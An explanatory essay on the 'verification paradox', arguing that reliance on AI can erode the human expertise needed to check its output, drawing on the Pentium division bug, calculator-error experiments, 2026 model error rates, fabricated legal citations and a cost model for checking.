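# The verification paradox: unreliable AI output and the human skill needed to check it

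## What the verification paradox says

The verification paradox is the argument that people who rely on an AI system can lose the knowledge they need to notice its mistakes, or never develop it, even though they still have to check its work.

A shopkeeper who adds up the day's takings on a calculator isn't expected to redo the sum, and would come to little harm from having half forgotten long addition. Now suppose a junior lawyer asks a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, for a memo on whether a client can get out of a lease. The memo reads well and cites cases, but the lawyer has to decide whether it is right. If the memo ends up in a court filing, checking it may also be a legal duty. *From Process to Evidence* (Williams, 2026) describes a model rule, issued by New York's courts in March 2026, that judges may adopt. It requires anyone who uses AI on a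 filing to review the text carefully and independently confirm that it contains no invented cases. To judge whether the memo's reasoning also holds up, the lawyer has to know something about leases, which lawyers have mostly learned about by writing memos like this one.

### The argument in four premises

1. The output errs often enough to need checking.
2. Checking it takes expertise in the subject.
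3. Relying on the tool erodes that expertise or stops it forming.
4. Nothing else can do the checking instead.

Conclusion: people who rely on the tool become less and less able to do the checking that its safe use requires.

Rejecting any one premise avoids the paradox. If premise 1 is false, the lawyer is in the shopkeeper's position, where forgetting how to do the work does little harm because the machine's answer is almost always right. If premise 2 is false, someone who knows no law could check the memo by a fixed routine, much as a person who cannot factor a large number can still check proposed factors by multiplying them. If premise 3 is false, the lawyer keeps learning about leases while using the model and can still check it. If premise 4 is false, the lawyer's ignorance matters much less, because a test, a second AI system or a colleague who works without the model can catch the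 mistakes.

The premises have to be true of the same task, and a single memo can contain several tasks. A reader can check whether a cited case exists by looking it up, and Williams counts citation checking as a defined task for which lawyers already have adequate software. Someone who does not know the area will find it much harder to tell whether the memo overlooked the decision that controls the dispute. So premise 2 fails for the first task but holds for the second. Osano (2026), in *Ascertaining Learning*, draws a similar line in university mathematics. A student can confirm a proposed solution to an equation by substituting it back in, even if they could never have found it themselves. Judging whether an exponential or a logistic curve is the right model of some growth process takes roughly the same competence as building the model. Osano therefore calls the tension "conditional rather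 than universal".

The premises also have to be true at the same time. If models became nearly perfect at lease law before lawyers forgot it, premise 1 would stop being true first, and the loss of skill would do little damage.

The four premises and the conclusion can all be true together, so the paradox is not a logical contradiction. They describe a practice that weakens the human skill that makes it safe to use. A law firm can let a model draft its memos because it employs lawyers who can check them, and it has such lawyers because, until recently, they drafted the memos themselves. The firm could go on like this for years before anything looked wrong. *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's paper on automated industrial plants, raised the same worry and opened by defining a paradox as a statement "seemingly absurd though perhaps really well-founded" (Bainbridge,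 1983). It does sound absurd that supervising a machine should make someone worse at supervising it. Whether the claim is well founded depends on the evidence for each premise.

### Not checking, being unable to check, and losing the ability

Discussions of the subject often conflate three claims: that people do not check AI output, that they cannot, and that they lose the ability to do so.

A partner with thirty years of lease work might sign the memo without reading it, despite being able to check it. The reason need not be laziness. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes research in which the pay needed to keep people reviewing rises sharply as the AI's errors become rarer, so an employer may rationally decide to go without the review.

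A junior lawyer in the first month of the job may read every line of the memo twice and still not see that a crucial case is missing. More time or a stronger sense of duty would not help much. *The Instrumental Dissolution of Typing* (2026) distinguishes this problem, whether the checker can recognize a wrong answer, from the problem of how many hours checking takes. But the junior's inability is not yet evidence against AI, because new lawyers have always missed things and the firm can give the memo to someone else.

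The claim about loss is that relying on the tool makes people less able to check its output than they would have been without it. This can happen in two ways. One is *deskilling*, in which a person loses a skill because a tool now does the work. The partner, after five years of approving memos, no longer spots what is missing. The other is never acquiring the skill, as with the junior who has never drafted a memo. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) includes both in its claim that "oversight degrades the overseer". Only this claim produces a paradox, because it is the only one in which using the tool causes the inability to check it.

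The two claims are easy to confuse. Stein's *When the Machine Is Usually Right*, an essay that credits several chatbots as co-authors, warns in its subtitle that many users cannot verify the output, but then says the real risk is people "not checking their work". The two problems may well feed each other, but they need different remedies. Telling the junior lawyer to read more carefully would address the partner's problem, not the junior lawyer's. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) is more careful. It distinguishes a reviewer who defers to an automated aid, an expert who has lost track of the current situation, and a reviewer whose competence has deteriorated, and it builds its model around the last.

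In principle, the claims are also easy to test separately. A researcher could give a reviewer who missed an error ample time and a good reason to look again. A reviewer who then finds the error had not been checking before, while one who still misses it was not able to find it. Neither result shows that the reviewer has lost skill. Showing that requires an earlier measurement of the reviewer's skill or a comparison with similar people who worked without the tool.

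### The terms, and how to score a checker

*Checking*, or verification, means judging whether an output is correct and fit for use, as distinct from producing it. *Unaided checking skill* is how well a person checks output without an automated checker.

A *silent error* is one that triggers no alarm, fails no test and looks normal, so someone has to go looking for it. The idea is familiar in programming. *Do Coding Agents Catch Their Own Bugs?* (2026) calls a defect silent if the code runs and returns a wrong answer without an error message, and loud if the code raises an error. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of how people oversee AI agents that write code, used a billing program with a silent defect. The program was supposed to subtract refunds from each member's total, but it ignored them and still passed the automatic checks. To expose the defect, someone has to think of checking a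 member with one charge and one equal refund, whose total should be zero.

The problem also arises in legal work, where Williams separates errors of commission, such as an invented citation or a misquoted source, from errors of omission, such as a controlling decision that the memo never mentions. A reader can look up a doubtful citation, but nothing in the memo shows that a decision is missing, so Williams concludes that the only way to find it is to redo the work.

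*Over-reliance* means accepting wrong output, and *under-reliance* means rejecting correct output. *Automation bias* is the tendency to follow an automated system's suggestion, or to miss a problem the system doesn't flag, despite contrary evidence. It is one cause of over-reliance, and lack of knowledge is another. The junior lawyer who accepts a bad memo because they know nothing about leases has no contrary evidence to ignore.

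Two numbers describe how well someone checks. The *hit rate* is the share of errors that the checker flags. The *false-alarm rate* is the share of correct outputs that the checker flags. Suppose a lawyer reviews 100 memos, of which 10 are wrong.

| | Wrong memos | Correct memos | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyer flags the memo | 7 | 9 | 16 |
| Lawyer accepts the memo | 3 | 81 | 84 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

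The lawyer caught 7 of the 10 wrong memos, a hit rate of 70 percent, and sent back 9 of the 90 good ones, a false-alarm rate of 10 percent. The three wrong memos that got through are cases of over-reliance, and the nine good ones that the lawyer sent back are cases of under-reliance.

A single accuracy score would hide most of this. The lawyer judged 88 of the 100 memos correctly, but a colleague who approved all of them unread would have scored 90, despite a hit rate of zero.

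The hit rate alone can also be misleading, because reviewers can raise it just by flagging more. In an example from Gan and Gan's model, an organization has let its reviewers' skill decline and then loses its automated checker. If the reviewers flag more freely, so that their false-alarm rate goes from 5 to 20 percent, the share of errors they catch rises from 21.5 to 50.6 percent with no gain in skill. The hit rate can also fall without a loss of skill. Suppose the lawyer in the table spends a year with the model and afterwards catches only 5 wrong memos in 10. If false alarms have meanwhile dropped from 9 to 3, the lawyer has probably just become more lenient. If there are still 9, the lawyer has become worse at telling good memos from bad, as premise 3 predicts.

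### Who has made the argument, and under what names

The argument has no settled name. For *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (2025), the AI company Anthropic surveyed 132 of its own engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them. It describes a "paradox of supervision", in which supervising Claude, the company's model, takes the coding skills that may atrophy from using Claude too much. The World Economic Forum's essay *The oversight paradox* (2026) applies the argument to human oversight in general, using the example of a lawyer who spends two years reviewing AI-drafted contracts and at some point can no longer sense a strategic omission. *The AI Deskilling Paradox*, by the journalist Samuel Greengard in Communications of the ACM, focuses on lost skill and discusses checking less.

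"Expertise paradox" usually refers to the version about people who never learn. In *The AI Expertise Paradox* (2026), Christopher Cotton and Lydia Scholle-Cotton of Queen's University in Ontario argue that tools which help novices perform more like experts also make them less likely to become experts. They add that a beginner who takes the time to master the material risks falling behind peers who just produce more with AI. *The Expertise Paradox* (Nordmark, 2026) applies the phrase to schools, where pupils may get less practice in the judgment that employers increasingly want. An earlier use, in a February 2025 post on Punya Mishra's blog, is closer to premise 2 alone. Mishra argued that working with AI demands expertise, and more effort from experts than they expect.

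*Vibe Researching as Wolf Coming* (2026), on AI agents in social science, states premise 2 most strongly. It describes a "verification gap" and asserts that "Verification requires the same expertise as production." The argument needs only a weaker claim, that checking depends on some knowledge people get by doing the work. Brookings' *Borrowed expertise* (2026) offers a reason why any damage might be slow to appear: much of today's gain from AI comes from people who built their judgment before they had AI.

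Two papers use very similar names for different claims. Yuvaraj (2025), in *The Verification-Value Paradox*, argues that lawyers must check AI output so thoroughly that checking takes up most of the time the AI saved. Yuvaraj's concern is the time checking takes, not whether lawyers are able to do it. Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, use the exact term "verification paradox" for a pattern in a small survey at a German institute. Participants turned to AI most for difficult problems, where their confidence that they could verify the answers was declining. This finding concerns where people rely on AI and doesn't show whether relying on it reduced their skill.

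Some of the engineers Anthropic interviewed were unworried. One thought AI had, if anything, sped up their learning, which contradicts premise 3. Another admitted that their skills were atrophying but expected them to come back if needed. A third objected that worrying about getting rusty assumes coding will someday return to the way it was, which they doubted. That is a fair reply to the fear of having to write code by hand again, but it doesn't address the paradox, which concerns the skill of supervising the model. Another engineer did raise that concern, saying that losing skills would matter less for doing tasks alone than for using AI on them safely.

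## Why people could stop checking calculators

A shopkeeper who trusts a calculator's total has almost certainly never tested the calculator. That trust is reasonable mainly because of other people's work and some simple facts about arithmetic.

### What makes a calculator safe to trust

A calculator does a narrow job, and its specification, the precise statement of what a correct result must satisfy, never changes. Except for division by zero, every division has exactly one right answer, to as many digits as the display can hold. If two people disagree about 6,766 divided by 12, either can settle it by multiplying the answer by 12.

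A calculator also gives the same answer to the same problem every time, so other people can rely on one person's test. An engineer who checks a division at the factory learns what every working calculator of that model will display for it, even years later and in another country. If the answers varied, passing the test would show that the calculator could get that division right, but not that it always would.

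Manufacturers test calculators heavily before selling them, and millions of users then test them further just by using them. Nobody can try every pair of numbers, so some faults get through. Users can still reasonably choose not to look for them if the faults rarely cause errors and anyone who finds one can prove it and tell everyone else. A fault in a famous computer chip shows how well these conditions can hold, and also where they are less reliable than they sound.

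### The Pentium division bug

Intel released the Pentium, a processor for personal computers, in 1993. It divided faster than its predecessor, the 486, because it worked out two binary digits of the answer per step instead of one, using a table of values built into the chip. Five entries in the table were missing, so the chip got some divisions slightly wrong, as did programs that relied on it, including the calculator in Microsoft Windows. MathWorks' *Pentium Division Bug Revisited*, which reprints a 1995 article by the mathematician Cleve Moler, gives the worst known case. The Pentium calculated 4,195,835 divided by 3,145,727 as 1.33373906 instead of 1.33382044, an error of about 61 parts per million, and nothing on the screen showed that the answer was wrong.

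How often the fault appeared depended on which numbers people divided. Intel put the rate at about 1 in 8.77 billion random divisions. Thomas Nicely, the Lynchburg College mathematician who discovered the flaw, reports a similar figure in *Pentium FDIV flaw* (2011). Of roughly 2.28 × 10⁴⁷ possible pairs of numbers, about 3 × 10³⁷ gave a wrong answer, or 1 in 7.6 billion. PVS-Studio's *Bug Inside* (2016) quotes Intel's estimate that an average spreadsheet user would encounter the flaw once in 27,000 years, which implies about 900 divisions a day.

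IBM objected that the numbers in real spreadsheets aren't random. According to its analysis, they clustered around the patterns that triggered the fault, so errors would occur thousands or millions of times more often than Intel said. At 900 divisions a day, a thousandfold increase would mean one error in 27 years, and a millionfold increase one every ten days. Nicely thought IBM was exaggerating. He pointed out that none of about a million Pentium owners had noticed anything in more than a year of use, but he recognized another possible explanation, that "almost all users are extremely sloppy in their work". His workplace provided better evidence. It left the faulty chips in two public computers and offered a reward to anyone who could show that the flaw had caused an error in ordinary use, and nobody collected it in five years.

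Nicely found the flaw because he had arranged to check his results. He was using several computers at once to count prime numbers and add up the reciprocals of twin primes, which are pairs of primes that differ by two. His program also recalculated values that other mathematicians had published, and computed the reciprocals by two different methods. He added a Pentium in March 1994, and on 13 June he saw that his count of the primes below 20 trillion disagreed with the published one.

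Nicely spent the next few months suspecting that the mistake was his own. He went through some 3,000 lines of his code, found a real fault in the compiler (the program that translates code for the machine) and for a while thought it was the cause. In October a new discrepancy appeared between the sums from the Pentium and a 486. He narrowed it down to a single operation, 1 divided by 824,633,702,441. He then reproduced the error in other programs and on other Pentiums, including a display model in an office supply shop, before he was certain that the chip was to blame. A feel for numbers would not have revealed an error several digits into a reciprocal like that, so he needed a second answer to compare it with.

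Nicely emailed his finding to about a dozen people on 30 October. According to MathWorks, a programmer in Norway confirmed the error within hours of hearing about it, and another in Germany posted two dozen more numbers that the chip handled badly. Tim Coe, an engineer in California, used that list to work out what the designers must have done and predict the worst case. He didn't own a Pentium, so he had to drive to a computer store to test his prediction. On 20 December Intel announced that it would replace the chips, which it later said cost $475 million.

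The same qualities that let people trust the chip made its failure easy to deal with. Anyone with a Pentium could type in one division and see the error. Because the chip failed in the same way every time, Moler, Coe and others could work out that all the divisors at risk fell within five narrow bands. Software could check for those bands before each division and, if the divisor fell in one, multiply both numbers by 15/16, which moved the divisor out of the band without changing the true answer. One careful user's discovery thus led to a fix that protected people who never checked a division themselves.

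Intel didn't make the failure public, though. The company had found the flaw in its own testing in May or June 1994, Nicely learned later, and hadn't told even its most valued customers. *Intel's $475 million error* (2024), a history of the episode, quotes Intel's description of the bug as "an extremely minor technical problem". Nicely feared that the cost of the recall would give manufacturers even more reason to keep quiet next time. Users who don't check rely partly on outsiders who can find a fault and have no reason to hide it.

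### What a reliable calculator still leaves to check

A calculator that works perfectly can still give the wrong result if the user presses a wrong key, multiplies instead of dividing, or misunderstands how the machine treats a minus sign. According to Nicely, chips are among the least likely sources of error in a computer's results, well behind software and the user's input. The manufacturer can't test for the user's mistakes, because only the user knows which calculation they meant to do. The usual defence is to have a rough idea of the answer and question any result that is far too large or has the wrong sign.

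Checking a calculator's answer takes only modest skill, but many people don't do it. LaCour, Cantú and Davis (2019), in *When calculators lie*, cite earlier research in which students almost never estimated an answer before calculating it and seldom looked critically at the result. In their own study, they also asked 120 students to simplify −5.25², which is negative because the minus sign applies after the squaring. Only 7 got it right. Most of the others multiplied 5.25 by itself on the calculator and left the result positive, so the error was theirs and not the calculator's.

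### The lying-calculator experiments

LaCour and colleagues programmed an on-screen calculator to give wrong answers and recorded who noticed. In the first of three experiments, they told 240 undergraduates at the University of Louisiana at Lafayette that they were helping to test a tutoring program. Each student used the calculator to work through six problems. For half of the students, it gave correct answers throughout. For the other 120, it added 15 percent to the answers to the third and fifth problems, so that 1994 minus 1942 came to 60 instead of 52, and 6,766 divided by 12 came to 648 instead of 563.83.

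The researchers counted a student as suspicious of an answer if the student retyped the calculation, or saw the false answer and entered the right one instead. Of the 94 students who used the calculator for the subtraction, 20 showed suspicion, a hit rate of 21 percent. For the division, it was 8 of 109, or 7 percent. Students whose calculator gave correct answers almost never retyped anything (under 2 percent on the subtraction and none on the division), so those who showed suspicion of the false answers were probably reacting to the error. When invited to comment on the study at the end, 4 of the 120 mentioned that something seemed wrong with the calculator.

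The 15 percent errors may have been too subtle. The researchers tried larger ones in pilot tests and found that only answers 120 percent too high made much difference. They used errors of that size in a second experiment, with 120 students at Texas Tech University, and added two problems whose false answers broke a basic rule, such as a negative answer for the product of two negative numbers. In a third experiment, they repeated the second with 122 students and offered $5 gift cards to 12 students drawn at random from the top 15 percent of performers.

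| Problem | Correct answer | Answer shown | Suspicious, no reward | Suspicious, reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1994 − 1942 | 52 | 114 | 53 of 87 (61%) | 53 of 96 (55%) |
| 6,766 ÷ 12 | 563.83 | about 1,240 | 16 of 110 (15%) | 28 of 94 (30%) |
| −9 × −7 | 63 | −63 | 42 of 72 (58%) | 29 of 75 (39%) |
| 0.5 × 0.9 | 0.45 | 3.45 | 26 of 99 (26%) | 36 of 94 (38%) |

Half the students were given the subtraction as a question about their grandmother's age, and the calculator's answer meant that a woman born in 1942 had turned 114 by 1994. The error in the division should also have been easy to catch, since 12 times 1,000 is already 12,000. Yet 94 of the 110 students who used the calculator for the division in the second experiment accepted its answer.

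The reward made no clear difference. Suspicion rose on two problems and fell on the other two, and a statistical comparison of the two experiments found no significant change on the subtraction and division problems. Students in the reward group scored higher on the accompanying mathematics questions than those in the earlier experiments, which LaCour and colleagues take as a sign that the offer motivated them. A small chance of winning $5 is a weak test of what people can do when the answer matters, but the result is evidence against the idea that the students simply weren't trying.

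In all three experiments, students who scored higher on numeracy tests were more likely to become suspicious, although they were no less likely to use the calculator in the first place. Trust in the device may have little to do with ability. When McCulloch, Kenney and Keene (2013) asked 111 advanced calculus students whether they trusted a solution produced with a graphing calculator or one produced without it, their choice was unrelated to how their teachers rated their mathematics. Strong and weak students may well rely on the calculator equally, but strong students have a better chance of noticing its errors.

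In the second and third experiments, students were also more suspicious when a problem described a familiar situation than when it consisted of bare numbers. An analysis across all three experiments suggested that making the error bigger had little effect by itself and raised suspicion mainly when the situation was familiar. Many students seem to have caught the 114 because they knew how long people live, without having any feel for the subtraction.

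The experiments left out students who did a problem in their heads, who might have been the best at catching errors, and they couldn't detect doubts that students felt but ignored. More importantly for premise 3, they had no comparison group of people who had grown up without calculators. In Times Higher Education's *Students fail to spot simple calculator errors* (2019), LaCour suggested that students today have had less practice at working out simple problems by hand than earlier generations. That may be true, but without such a comparison, the experiments can't show why the skill was weak.

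### Whether calculators wore arithmetic away

Classroom trials come closer to answering that question. *Improving Mathematics in Key Stages Two and Three* (Hodgen, Foster and colleagues, 2018) reviewed research on teaching mathematics to pupils aged 9 to 14 and found two usable meta-analyses (studies that pool the results of many others) of calculator use. Hembree and Dessart (1986) covered 79 studies and Ellington (2003) covered 54. Both compared pupils who had used calculators in class with pupils who hadn't, and expressed the difference in standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores are spread.

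On tests of calculation without a calculator, Hembree and Dessart found a small advantage of 0.14 for pupils who had used one, while Ellington found almost no difference (−0.02). The exception was the fourth grade, at about age nine or ten, where Hembree and Dessart found that calculator use left pupils 0.15 worse off. That figure rests on only seven studies, but children that age are still learning basic arithmetic, so the result is what one would expect if calculators can stop a skill from forming more easily than they can remove an existing one. Ellington's later meta-analysis, from 2006, covers graphing calculators, and Hodgen and colleagues set it aside because few of its studies involved children this young.

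How teachers used calculators seems to have made a large difference. In an English project of the 1980s and 1990s, children used calculators throughout primary school, while their teachers also taught mental arithmetic methods and expected them to decide when a calculator was worth using. A follow-up study found that these children were more fluent in arithmetic than a comparison group and used calculators less often.

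These results are reassuring about schools but are weaker evidence about adults who have used calculators for thirty years. Most of the studies in Ellington's 2003 analysis tested pupils as soon as the teaching ended, and too few retested them later to show whether the effects lasted. The studies also measured how well pupils could produce answers, not whether they could spot a wrong one. LaCour and colleagues cite more recent studies in which people who habitually use calculators have weaker mathematical skills. But people who find arithmetic hard have more reason to use a calculator, so this correlation can't show whether the calculator use or the weaker skills came first.

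Schools also took steps to protect arithmetic skills. Ardito (2023), in *Contra generative AI detection in higher education assessments*, recalls that after some early bans, teachers stopped teaching certain skills, such as working out logarithms from printed tables. They kept teaching basic arithmetic and tested it in rooms where pupils couldn't use calculators. The meta-analyses therefore describe children whose teachers still made them practise. They don't show what would have happened if schools had handed out calculators and stopped teaching arithmetic.

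### Why weak checking cost so little

Even with this protection, many of the university students in LaCour's experiments couldn't tell, or didn't consider, whether a calculator's answer was absurd. Yet calculators haven't caused a crisis, and the Pentium's error rate helps to explain why. Suppose one owner of a faulty chip notices 7 percent of its wrong answers, like the students who saw 648, and another notices all of them. On Intel's figure, the second owner avoids less than one additional error in 8.77 billion divisions. Hardly anyone would practise long division for that, or miss the skill if they lost it. If the chip had been wrong once in a hundred divisions, the same difference in skill would have prevented about nine errors in every thousand. Language models are far less reliable than a Pentium.

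The chip's reliability didn't prevent users' own mistakes. A student who accepts an age of 114 from a calculator that gives wrong answers would presumably also accept it after mistyping a date. Nicely thought that a single machine's answer was never enough for calculations on which someone's life might depend. He advised people to run them in two entirely different ways and compare the results. In the years after the Pentium affair, he encountered more than fifty other machine errors, from causes such as defective memory chips. In several cases, he would have suspected nothing if a second computer hadn't given a different answer.

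## How language model errors differ, and when checking pays

The flawed Pentium got only about one division in several billion wrong. Nobody can give a single figure like that for language models, because their error rate depends on the kind of task, its length and even the wording of the request. The best models are now right more than 99 percent of the time on some tasks but still fail more often than they succeed on others.

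### Error rates in 2026

Models have become very reliable on short problems of a familiar type. *How Reliable Are LLMs When It Comes to Playing Dice?* (Avena, Bet and Busoni, 2026) tested eight commercial models, each with and without step-by-step reasoning, on 50 exercises from an Italian university textbook on probability. The average score was 96 percent, and nine of the 16 setups scored above 99 percent, so a person checking every answer from one of those nine would find almost no errors.

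AA-Omniscience, a test of factual questions run by the company Artificial Analysis, lets a model decline to answer. Its "hallucination rate" is easy to misread because it covers only the questions a model didn't answer correctly. *Bigger models are not the way* (arrowtsx.dev, 2026) explains that the rate is the share of those questions on which the model gave a false answer instead of declining. In June 2026, GPT-5.5 had a rate of 86 percent. By November, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, then unreleased, had reached 4.2 percent on an updated version of the test. *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) reports that this was the lowest rate of any model that got at least 45 percent of the questions right.

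Someone deciding whether to check a model's answers needs to know what fraction of the answers it gives are wrong. Suppose Gemini 4 Carbon got 45 of 100 questions right. It would have answered about 2 of the other 55 wrongly and declined the rest, so about 1 in 20 of its answers would be false. A model that got the same 45 right but had GPT-5.5's rate of answering wrongly instead of declining would give 47 false answers, so more of its answers would be false than correct.

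A model has more chances to go wrong on longer tasks. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks the model has a 50% chance of completing. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on tasks with checkable answers, mostly in software, up from about an hour in March 2025. These estimates are rough. METR (2026) earlier gave Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a margin of error from under 2 hours to over 20.

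An agent with a 27-hour horizon still fails half of the tasks that take people 27 hours. If it were equally likely to go wrong in every hour of work, it would complete about 80 percent of 9-hour tasks, and it would reach 99 percent only on tasks of about 23 minutes. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, cite an analysis in which METR's earlier results fit this pattern. The fit can only be approximate, because Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes were barely harder for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rose steadily with length.

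Agents do worse on real work than on METR's tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often coding agents finished the company's researchers' tasks without human help. In October they completed 46 percent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35 percent of those that would take four to eight, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). Both figures had at least doubled since March. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), by the technology writer Ramez Naam, compares them with METR-based forecasts, and its ratios imply that OpenAI's agents reach 80 percent success only on tasks of about 12 minutes.

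Some of these failures are obvious without checking. An agent that gets stuck and asks for help has failed, but nobody is likely to mistake its work for a finished product. The share of errors that someone has to look for must therefore be lower than the failure rate, and OpenAI's figures don't show how much lower.

Models remain weak at work that depends on judgment. METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff considered none of the designs useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). The research group Epoch AI gave six models, including the leading ones from Anthropic and OpenAI, tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of employees (Hong, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026). Premise 1, that AI output is wrong often enough to need checking, is therefore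 false for many textbook exercises but clearly true for long or open-ended work.

### What the errors look like

A language model's wrong answers are usually as fluent as its right ones. A junior lawyer who doesn't understand a subject often writes a vague or clumsy memo, which warns the reader. A model's memo may give no such warning. Damien Charlotin, a researcher who tracks fabricated legal citations, told AFP that citations are especially easy to imitate because they always have the same format (*Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs*, 2026). He added that no lawyer knows every past case, so the only way to find out whether one exists is to look it up. Fluency may also make readers less skeptical. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) cites research showing that people tend to judge text true if it is easy to process.

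Errors are also spread unevenly across tasks that look alike. Avena and colleagues gave their models textbook exercises and 20 probability problems in which the intuitive answer is wrong. The average score was 96 percent on the exercises and 59 percent on the 20 problems, where the best setup scored 84 percent.

One of the 20 was a disguised version of the Monty Hall problem. In the original, a contestant picks one of three doors, hoping for a car. The host, who knows where the car is, opens another door to reveal a goat, and the contestant does better to switch to the remaining door. In the new version, the goats are replaced by two sheep, and the contestant wants one particular sheep, which the host can't tell from the other. The host picks at random from the unchosen doors that hide a sheep, and the one he opens reveals the ordinary sheep. This was certain to happen if the contestant's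 door hides the special sheep, but had only a 50% chance if it hides the car. The contestant's door is therefore twice as likely to hide the special sheep as the car, and the right choice is to stay. Several models gave the famous answer, "switch". A user who had seen the same models solve the original correctly would have had little reason to expect this mistake.

Similar gaps occur in ordinary work. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25 percent of those that involved writing code to run finished models. Both are routine jobs at an AI company, and an outsider could hardly have guessed which the agents would do badly.

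Changing the wording of a question, or the model, can change the answer. When Avena and colleagues disguised well-known paradoxes without altering the underlying mathematics, scores fell by more than 20 percent on average. Adding a wrong answer as the user's own opinion cut scores by 11 percent, or by 34 percent when the suggestion came with faulty reasoning from another model. The test used few problems, so these percentages are imprecise, and newer models may do better, but accuracy fell in every setup. A newer or larger model isn't always safer. On the June AA-Omniscience figures, Anthropic's very large Fable 5 had a hallucination rate of 48 percent, against 36 percent for its Opus 4.8. Unlike an engineer testing a calculator, a lawyer who finds that a chatbot handled one lease question well learns little about how it will handle the next one, or the same one after an update.

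The hardest errors to notice are omissions, because they leave nothing on the page to look up. In *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026), the nonprofit Free Law Project describes tests that Harvey, a legal AI company, ran on AI-written legal briefs. Even the strongest models sometimes dropped good arguments from earlier filings or conceded points the client didn't need to give up. The cases they cited were real, and the briefs could look like ordinary legal writing.

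Omissions also make it difficult to measure the error rate of document summaries. A checker can compare every statement in a lease summary with the lease and find them all accurate, even though the summary leaves out the clause that lets the tenant leave early. Whether that counts as an error depends on why the reader wanted the summary, but a score that counts only false statements would not include this omission.

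### Fabricated citations in court

In 2023 a federal judge in Manhattan sanctioned two lawyers for filing a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had made up. Charlotin has since built a database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI, along with a few in which nobody confirmed the use of AI. It listed 712 cases in December 2025, when *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (Ochsner) reported five or six new ones a day. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) put the total at 2,334 by 23 November 2026. Most involve people representing themselves, but Hicks counts more than 800 that involve licensed lawyers.

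New cases have become less frequent during 2026. Charlotin logged 462 in the first quarter, 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 in the fourth by late November. He mainly credits better models and tools, and he doesn't consider the problem major. These counts don't show how common fabrication is, because nobody knows how many filings used AI and the database omits fake citations that no court noticed. For academic papers, Naito cites an estimate that about one in twenty of those accepted by expert reviewers in 2025 at NeurIPS and USENIX Security, two leading computer science conferences, contained at least two references that were probably invented.

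The court cases are better evidence that people don't check citations than that they can't. Anyone can look up a citation, and Free Law Project offers a free tool for this. In one case, lawyers for the insurer State Farm put nonexistent authorities in eight filings. According to Brinsa's *Legal AI Can Fail Before It Answers*, the lawyer who had used the AI believed that it checked citations itself. Lawyers don't always check properly even after being caught. In June 2026, Masnick reported on the blog Techdirt that lawyers for an American campaign group had replaced a brief citing fake cases with a corrected version that cited more of them.

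Looking up a citation also doesn't show whether the case supports the argument. In *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, Brinsa describes a Delaware lawyer who learned that quotations in his brief didn't exist. The cases were real, so he removed the quotation marks but left his inaccurate account of the cases in place. The court ordered him to pay $2,500. Someone had to read the decisions to catch that error. According to Hicks, catching a dropped argument takes a lawyer who knows both the client and the case. Fabricated citations are the easiest of these errors to catch, and their decline is little evidence that the others are declining too.

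### When checking pays

Whether a check is worth making depends on four quantities. Let *p* be the chance that an output contains an error, *d* the chance that the checker catches it (the hit rate), *L* the loss if the error gets through, and *c* the cost of the check. Without a check, the average loss per output is p × L. With one, the average cost is c plus p × (1 − d) × L, which is the loss from errors the checker misses. Checking is cheaper when

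p × d × L > c.

Suppose 2 percent of a law firm's AI-drafted memos contain a serious error, each error that gets through costs the firm $5,000, and a check takes $40 of a lawyer's time. A lawyer who catches 80 percent of these errors prevents, on average, 0.02 × 0.8 × $5,000 = $80 of losses per memo, so the check pays. A lawyer who catches 30 percent prevents only $30 per memo, which is less than the check costs.

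| Average cost per memo | No check | Check, d = 0.8 | Check, d = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking | $0 | $40 | $40 |
| Errors that get through | $100 | $20 | $70 |
| Total | $100 | $60 | $110 |

With these figures, checking saves money only if the lawyer catches more than 40 percent of the errors. At the Pentium's error rate, even a $40 check that caught every error would save money only if a mistake could cost more than $350 billion.

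Looking up citations is worthwhile at much lower error rates than reviewing a whole memo. If looking up a citation takes $2 of someone's time and reliably exposes a case that doesn't exist, it pays whenever more than one citation in 2,500 is fake, assuming the same $5,000 loss. A lawyer who has forgotten everything about leases can still look up a citation, but the chance of noticing a missing argument depends much more on what the lawyer knows.

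The rule leaves out some costs. A checker who sends back good memos wastes other people's time, and the firm should count that time as part of *c*. The person deciding whether to check may also bear only part of the loss. If half of the $5,000 falls on the client, the skilled lawyer's check saves the firm $40, which is the same as the check costs. The check is still well worth making for the firm and client together.

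Losing skill can therefore make it rational to stop checking. Suppose the lawyer's hit rate falls from 0.8 to 0.3 after years of approving AI-drafted memos. The firm now saves $10 a memo by dropping the review, and a manager who looked only at current costs would be right to drop it. But the firm then loses $100 a memo to errors, $40 more than the $60 that checking and errors together used to cost. If the firm had stopped checking because the models had improved, its losses from errors would be lower too, but here the models are as unreliable as before. A lawyer who doesn't realize that their hit rate has fallen may keep checking, at a total cost of $110 a memo, while the firm believes the memos are safe.

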